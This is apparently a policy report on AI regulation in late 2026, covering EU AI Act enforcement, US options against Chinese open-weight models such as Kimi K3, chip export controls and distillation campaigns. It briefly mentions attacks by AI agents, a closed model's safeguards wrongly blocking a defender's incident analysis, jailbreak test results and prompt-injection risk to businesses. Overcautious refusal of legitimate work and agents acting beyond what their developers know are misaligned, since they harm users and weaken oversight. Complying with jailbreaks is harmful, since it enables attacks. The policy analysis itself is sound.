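At the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' own results.

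On 6 November, the Commission sent its second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, and what the companies had changed in response. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

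The Commission was still gathering information in late November. In an open letter, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged it to move on to evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs ways to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Verification would be especially useful for Chinese models, because the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption depends on a figure that the developer usually supplies.

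Verification will need more staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, and the New York Times later put the safety unit at about 40. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and regulators normally start with questions. But Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI argued that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

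### Complying with the Act or leaving the EU market

European rules sometimes spread beyond Europe because companies find it easier to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. She argues that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions.

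Some of these conditions hold for AI. Training is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe. If it tests a model thoroughly for the AI Office, customers elsewhere also benefit from any problems it fixes. But a company can easily launch the same model late in Europe, or not at all, while releasing it elsewhere.

In September 2024, Meta withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, having earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation. Two months later, the Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU from the licence for its open-weight model Hunyuan-Large. These cases show that an open-weight developer can leave the European market by changing a few lines of a licence, although Europeans can still find and download the files. The Act itself may not have prompted either decision, since both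 came before its duties for models applied and Meta's complaint was largely about data protection.

The Commission's guidelines partly close this loophole. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, so the duties fall on a company that officials can reach. A small software firm could rarely meet them because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model, so in practice it would have to choose a different model. This would keep the original model out of many commercial products, but it wouldn't stop someone from running it privately to attack a European network.

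Whether a developer stays in the EU market probably depends on how much it earns there. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose €4 billion in yearly revenue by leaving, while the maximum fine would be €600 million. It would therefore prefer to stay, and losing access to the market should worry it more than the fine. A developer that gives its model away and has no European customers loses almost nothing by leaving, so the Act puts the least pressure on the developers who are already hardest to reach.

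Blocking a major American or Chinese model would also hurt the European businesses that depend on it. Virkkunen wants Europe to build its own models faster to end this dependence. Trump has also put pressure on the EU. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

Other governments have so far shown little sign of copying the Act. The New York Times found that delays, staff shortages and fears about competitiveness had turned a law once hailed as a blueprint into a cautionary tale. Virkkunen expects serious incidents to bring reluctant countries back to regulation. Meanwhile, she is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor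 AI safety.

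## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek: restricting a foreign model that anyone can download

In January 2025, before the AI Act's duties for model providers began, Italy used data-protection law against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek had just published R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and offered it free in a chatbot app. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the app what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, opened an investigation and ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

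The Garante based its order on the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante therefore didn't have to show that the model was dangerous. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before, which stopped new downloads there, but the website reportedly still worked for many Italians.

Anyone could still download R1's weights from Hugging Face under a licence that allows commercial use, and Microsoft had begun offering the model through its own cloud service a day before the order. The order didn't apply to those copies, but it didn't need to for the Garante's purpose, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer or on Microsoft's sends no data to DeepSeek. An order of this kind works when the harm comes from the developer's service, but it wouldn't stop a model from helping people break into computers, because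 that ability comes with the weights.

### Keeping a model off government systems

Keeping a model off government systems is easier, because governments can tell their staff and suppliers what to use. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. In the United States, a Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

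Even a narrow ban works only if officials know which models they are using. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Two proposals in Congress cover models hidden inside other products. On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would also stop federal agencies from buying software built on a restricted Chinese model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar provision in the Senate's defence bill. It would keep the models of at least ten Chinese companies out of the Defense Department, along with any model substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation.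 The distillation clause would be hard to apply because a model trained on another model's answers need not contain any of its weights.

### Washington's options after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that K3 ranked first on a front-end coding leaderboard based on blind tests by developers. K3 was also fairly cheap to run. A common set of tests cost $0.95 per task with K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

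K3 probably falls outside the American state laws. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA (2026), which lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. By the usual rule, Moonshot would have reached the states' threshold only by training K3 on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

That is 160 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Later stages of training also count, so the estimate can't show whether K3 passes the higher threshold. K3 would pass the EU's lower threshold with only 16 trillion tokens.

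Officials in Washington considered several ways to restrict Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had already considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. By July 2026, officials were leaning towards procurement limits, security warnings and regulatory pressure, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) also lists a national emergency order against transactions involving Chinese models, compulsory disclosure, and summonses before hostile congressional committees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that distil American models. Beijing threatened reprisals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban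 on Open-Weights Models*.

Most of these tools are poorly suited to restricting a file that anyone can download. The Entity List mainly controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, was already on the list when it published its latest GLM model, and Americans could still download it. An emergency order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could cover imports, but the act exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban the video app TikTok, and companies could argue that it also covers published weights.

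Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. It did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

American companies that build on open-weight models objected quickly. On 22 July, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that a ban would act as "a tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products, according to JP Schnapper-Casteras, a venture-capital lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council.

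Two days later, larger companies published their own letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft organised it and 235 companies had signed by early August. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and Meta. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed over the following weekend. OpenAI had recently joined Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, although an OpenAI spokesperson had also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

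Anthropic didn't sign the letter, making it the main holdout from an industry effort against regulation. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted stricter controls on chips and distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

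Critics such as David Sacks said Anthropic was protecting its own business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. According to Just Security's article, his policy against distillation would probably lead to a ban that covers only Chinese models and rests on unproven allegations. Amodei doesn't ask for such a ban in his post, but he doesn't specify the "policy interventions" he wants against distillers either.

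### The 4 August exemption and what followed

In June, Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, officials told American AI companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

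The decision changed little for Moonshot. It could have ignored a voluntary programme anyway, and American officials could still test its published models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The decision matters more if it also exempts American open-weight models, as parts of The Straits Times' report suggest, because the programme would then leave out open-weight releases, which developers cannot take back.

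By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List in response to the distillation allegations, according to Zhou. In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using the models without provoking the industry or Beijing. The Straits Times reported on 18 November that Washington had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

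Two days later, the Republican chairmen of two House committees went further, asking for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and for their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations that Yeni Şafak lists don't include a general ban on private use.

According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed in early December to include limits on chip and equipment sales in the final defence bill. Congress was thus closer to restricting the hardware for future Chinese models than to restricting the use of models already published.

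The threats had not visibly deterred customers. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, were all Chinese. That month Moonshot released a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and charged a third less for it, according to prices in Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026).

### Where a rule could intervene

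Sanctions on Moonshot, K3's developer, would stop Americans from paying the company, so they would lose access to its hosted service. A large company that needed a commercial licence could no longer negotiate one. Some new Chinese licences require large users to negotiate, according to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Moonshot would lose revenue, which might make it more cautious about its next release, but people who already had K3's weights could keep using them.

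The US government could instead order Hugging Face, an American company, to take the files down. That would stop the easiest downloads, though a Chinese website could still host the files and users could share copies. Altered copies would be harder to remove. Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone, Cheung and Wang report, and someone can rename a copy without disclosing its origin.

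Cloud providers have unusual influence over K3 because few people can run it at home. Stored at four bits per parameter, the weights occupy about

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most users therefore have to rent hardware or buy access from a company that already runs the model. Nvidia has offered such access since 20 August. A host like Nvidia can restore some of the control over users that Moonshot gave up when it published the weights. In a June report, CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department establish security-testing practices for cloud companies that run untrusted developers' models. But a company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer is running on them, and an American rule wouldn't bind a foreign host that does no business in the United States. It would also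 do little about smaller models that run on a single office computer.

A ban on business use would be easier to enforce against large companies, which have a lot to lose. It would affect Airbnb and also DoorDash, which uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a startup that has improved one, or an improved version hosted in Europe. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Regulators would have to decide how much of Kimi must remain in a model for the ban to apply.

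To enforce a ban against individuals, officials would have to find model files on private computers. Law-abiding people, including the researchers who study these models, would mostly comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Someone planning to use a model to rob a bank would already face a long prison sentence, so an extra penalty for downloading it would probably do little to deter them.

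### Malicious users and honest businesses

Amodei argued that banning Chinese models from American businesses would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Recent break-ins in South Korea support his argument. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool, built to test network defences, that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not have stopped the attacker from downloading the tool or the model.

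If a ban led American cloud companies to stop offering the model, it could make some attacks less convenient, because criminals also use rented computers. But anyone able to breach a bank could probably find another host for the model.

A model can also harm a business that uses it honestly, a risk Amodei's argument doesn't address. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. American comparison models answered 8%. If a company lets such a model read customers' messages and act on them, an outsider may be able to trick the model into misusing the company's systems. Rules for businesses could reduce this danger. Security requirements for all models, wherever they came from, would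 target it more precisely than a ban on Chinese ones, because the figures apply only to the DeepSeek versions tested.

### Whether openness helps defenders

The letter's signatories argued that many researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. For example, after Hugging Face was attacked that month, it first tried to analyse the break-in with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards treated the work as hacking and blocked it. The company then analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own computers, according to Just Security.

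Strict safeguards can therefore obstruct defenders when they most need help. A company can reduce this problem without publishing its weights, as Anthropic did in April when it gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive work. But this helps only the defenders the company selects, whereas Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval to use GLM-5.2.

Attackers can also use K3 without approval. The British and American government testing institutes examined the model in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to attack computer systems. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a danger mainly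 to small, weakly protected organisations.

K3 did much worse than the leading American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing through any of them. The best American models, tested with the safeguards of their public versions switched off, did so for 20 flaws on average.

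That gap seems to have narrowed quickly. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The House Homeland Security Committee doesn't name the developer in the report's foreword, and an American developer has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a Chinese rival. But NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber operations.

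Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on how fast the defenders can act. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so a skilled security team may gain as much from an open model as its attackers do. A small hospital that installs updates months late may gain less. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face episode is not evidence against that fear, but Amodei offered no test result showing that current open-weight models can provide such help. He wanted tests before release to answer that question.

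### Testing before release when foreign releases continue

American or European law can reach the developers of many open-weight models before release. American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Reflection AI's Beam, while France's Mistral AI falls under the EU AI Act. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which includes Mistral and Thinking Machines, already pools computing power and evaluation tools, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The coalition aims to build open frontier models, but its members could agree not to publish one that failed a common test.

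The testers would have to remove a model's safeguards first, as an attacker would, because otherwise a dangerous model could pass by refusing to answer. The House chairmen estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

If Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models, the value of blocking an American model depends on what people can already download. K3 scored about 32% on the exploit-writing test. If an American open-weight model scored 30%, blocking it would do little to stop an attacker who could use K3, and businesses that wanted an open model might choose the Chinese one.

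By contrast, blocking the release of an American model that scored 76%, like the best closed ones, would keep that ability from the public until a foreign developer matched it and published the weights. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Security teams could use those months to fix flaws, but the delay would be too short to develop new vaccines or add hospital capacity.

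Testing a foreign model can provide a warning even when it can't stop the release. The institutes published their findings on K3 on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the weights. They could do this only because Moonshot had first offered K3 as a hosted service. When a developer publishes the weights on the first day, the warning has to come afterwards. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to issue one within 72 hours.

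Just Security's article proposes that any capable model must pass a test before it can be sold in the United States. China already screens foreign and domestic AI services before they reach its public, though for political content. The US requirement would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate as long as it wanted American customers, and could keep a model that failed the test off American cloud services. It would not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights abroad.

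Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. Beijing is already considering its own restrictions. Draft export controls from October would cover models with at least two trillion parameters, a size K3 exceeds, but Shivam notes that weights already public would reportedly be exempt.

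## Chips and distillation: limiting what a foreign developer can obtain

The US government can't order Moonshot to test its next model, but it can make the chips for that model harder to get by regulating the companies that supply them. American companies design the most capable AI chips, so American law can reach most of the supply. Chinese developers also benefit from the answers of the strongest American models, which they can use to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

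The number of chips limits how large a model a developer can train. Training compute is the number of chips, multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second, multiplied by the length of training in seconds. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. To reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about

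10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

With half as many chips, a foreign developer would have to train for twice as long, accept a smaller training run or find a more efficient method. Distillation is one such method, and Anthropic argues that it lets Chinese developers partly evade chip controls.

### Which chips may go to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The main rules in early December 2026 were as follows.

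| How a Chinese developer might get chips | American rule |
|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's H200 or a comparable chip for use in China | Needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for use in China | Blocked in practice |
| Buy advanced chips through a subsidiary abroad | Needs a licence |
| Rent a large amount of computing in a foreign data centre | The data centre's supplier needs a licence, since 19 November 2026 |
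| Rent a small amount of computing abroad | No licence under the November rule |
| Rent computing in an American data centre | Not covered by the November rule |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. BIS used to presume it would refuse applications to sell the chip to China, but in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the seller may ship no more than half as many to China as it ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States.

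American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Beijing restricted imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

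On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had long argued for selling to China, resigned earlier that month but has since returned as chief executive, so the halt may not last. The law still allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China under licence.

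### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could still rent the best chips when they were unable to buy them. In October 2023, BIS banned unlicensed shipments of advanced chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention renting. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries soon began filling with Nvidia chips for Chinese customers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to cover such rentals, but by early November the Senate had not voted on it.

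BIS acted without waiting for the Senate. Under its November rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

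At the rate used above, 760 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months but would take ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Splitting the larger run across nearly 40 data centres, each just below the limit, would not get around the rule. The sites would have to be linked to train a single model, and the rule counts linked data centres as one.

The rule reaches foreign data centres through the chips they own. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it still applies to chips built into foreign-made servers, and when a data centre takes on Chinese customers later. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese ones. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. A Malaysian company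 with no office in the United States therefore has a reason to comply if it wants more American chips.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so BIS would have to check what each customer used the chips for. The exemption could cover a large amount of computing. Most of the known rented chips are in the Malaysian state of Johor, and one company, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of the firm that runs the two biggest data centres there, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

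The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. It now claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used most of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster call its claims about past rentals "contestable".

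### How Moonshot got its chips

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026).

Whether this was illegal depends partly on how Moonshot got the servers. BIS confirmed in guidance that a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence to buy such chips even in Thailand (Crowell & Moring, 2026). But until November, many companies believed that they could lawfully rent the chips abroad.

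The Information reported a different source of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Moonshot reportedly trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips and combined computing from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough. It also reportedly used about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, though this figure is unconfirmed. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, above the EU's threshold but below the American states'.

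The strongest evidence is in documents filed with regulators in Beijing. In August, Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which are also Blackwell chips, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the contracts probably cover about 256. They show that Moonshot could get Blackwell chips, but not that it trained K3 on them, because it had already released K3 in July and 256 chips would have been far too few.

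Three people told CNBC that Moonshot had also tried to rent Blackwell systems in Europe, and one of them mentioned groups of 8,000 chips or more. Two of CNBC's four sources thought Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to run its model for customers. Nobody told CNBC that Moonshot had completed a deal.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. In June, Anthropic made a similar allegation against Alibaba, and by autumn it had reported campaigns involving seven Chinese laboratories.

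Anthropic alleged in its September report on misuse that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware reported the allegation in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts in July to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before answering. Such reasoning is especially useful for distillation. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that a single group was behind all of it. It counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, but did not claim that all of them had succeeded.

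Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI's evidence doesn't contradict this. The requests it describes peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot released K3, so most of them came too late to help train it. Anthropic's allegations are harder for Moonshot to dismiss because they date back to February, before K3's release.

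Outsiders can't check most of this because the American companies haven't published the account records they hold. Those companies also compete with the developers they accuse. The records could show that someone collected answers in bulk under false names, but not whether a developer then trained a model on those answers. Similar answers from two models don't prove that a developer did so either.

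### What companies can do and what needs a state

A company can forbid distillation in its terms of service, check who its customers are, hide its models' reasoning and close suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a company can greatly limit distillation without government help.

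A distiller can respond to one company's defences by copying another company's model. In October, The Information's sources claimed that Anthropic's defences had driven DeepSeek and Moonshot to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to copy, and that both had relied heavily on its answers to train their latest models. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published technical evidence for this. If the sources are right, Anthropic's safeguards protected Anthropic but may have done little to slow the Chinese developers.

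The companies can reduce this problem by warning one another. OpenAI shared its findings with the government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. However, antitrust law limits agreements between companies to block accounts.

A company can also sue a distiller for breaking the company's terms of service. But proving who controlled thousands of false accounts would be slow, and a Chinese laboratory with no assets in the United States could ignore the judgment.

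Only a state can impose sanctions, prosecute people or cut a developer off from suppliers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against them. A criminal law would do little to engineers who stay in Beijing, but it could deter the middlemen in other countries who sell them accounts. Trade measures could affect the engineers' laboratory directly. Anthropic argues that chip controls also hinder distillation, because a developer still needs a lot of computing power to train on the answers it has collected.

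### Whether the limits slow Chinese developers

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their AI computing in November 2026. For the large clusters that can train the most advanced models, the share was about a third, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These numbers are uncertain. ChinaTalk describes them as illustrative, and in April it had put the rented share of all Chinese computing at more than a third.

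Its model also estimates that for every 10 percentage points of rented computing the November rule stops, China's frontier computing would fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. If BIS refuses four-fifths of the applications and Chinese companies get a quarter of the refused computing anyway, the rule would stop 60% of the renting and cause a delay of six or seven months. These estimates cover only computing, and distillation could shorten the resulting delay in capability.

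Smuggling is the main reason to expect less from chip export controls. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Neither case has established guilt, but given the sums involved, a licence requirement probably will not stop all the trade.

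Export controls can make chips more expensive even when some buyers evade them. Moonshot's August contracts valued each server at about four and a half times the American price. At that price, the same money buys less than a quarter as many chips.

Chinese developers had complained of chip shortages even before the new rule. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of K3's launch because it didn't have enough chips to serve more users. The model's popularity caused some of that shortage, but American laboratories can respond to such demand by buying or renting the latest chips.

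A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing, according to VOA. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was already late by the 26th. The rule was then only a week old, and existing data centres had until February to get a licence, so the rule probably wasn't the only cause of the delay. One source thought it could push the release into 2027.

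Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination of chip controls and measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. But the founder of a Chinese education company said that firms that only build products with AI had barely noticed the restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). That makes sense, because such firms can keep using existing models.

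China's own chips could eventually fill the gap. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed itself, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. For now, China makes too few of these chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate leaves out Alibaba and other Chinese chipmakers, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that the controls work. But there was a shortage in July, when customers were reportedly waiting up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips.

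Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical. A long training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing too often, and Chinese developers have not yet shown they can do this on domestic chips at close to the performance of leading Western laboratories.

### The dispute over slowing down and reaching an agreement

Anthropic's best argument for chip controls is that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, companies will feel pressure to release new models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thought stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its own six-week delay would be a much smaller sacrifice with a two-year lead than with a six-month lead.

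But a lead over China would not by itself make anyone slow down. American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so they could use up the whole lead competing with each other. In its paper, Anthropic also seeks the lead for other purposes, including military deterrence and a larger share of the world market. Using the lead to gain time for safety work would still require a pact that the companies kept or a law that bound them all.

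Critics argue that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first. But he thinks the shift to domestic chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Once Chinese developers can train frontier models on Chinese chips, the United States can no longer slow them by withholding American chips.

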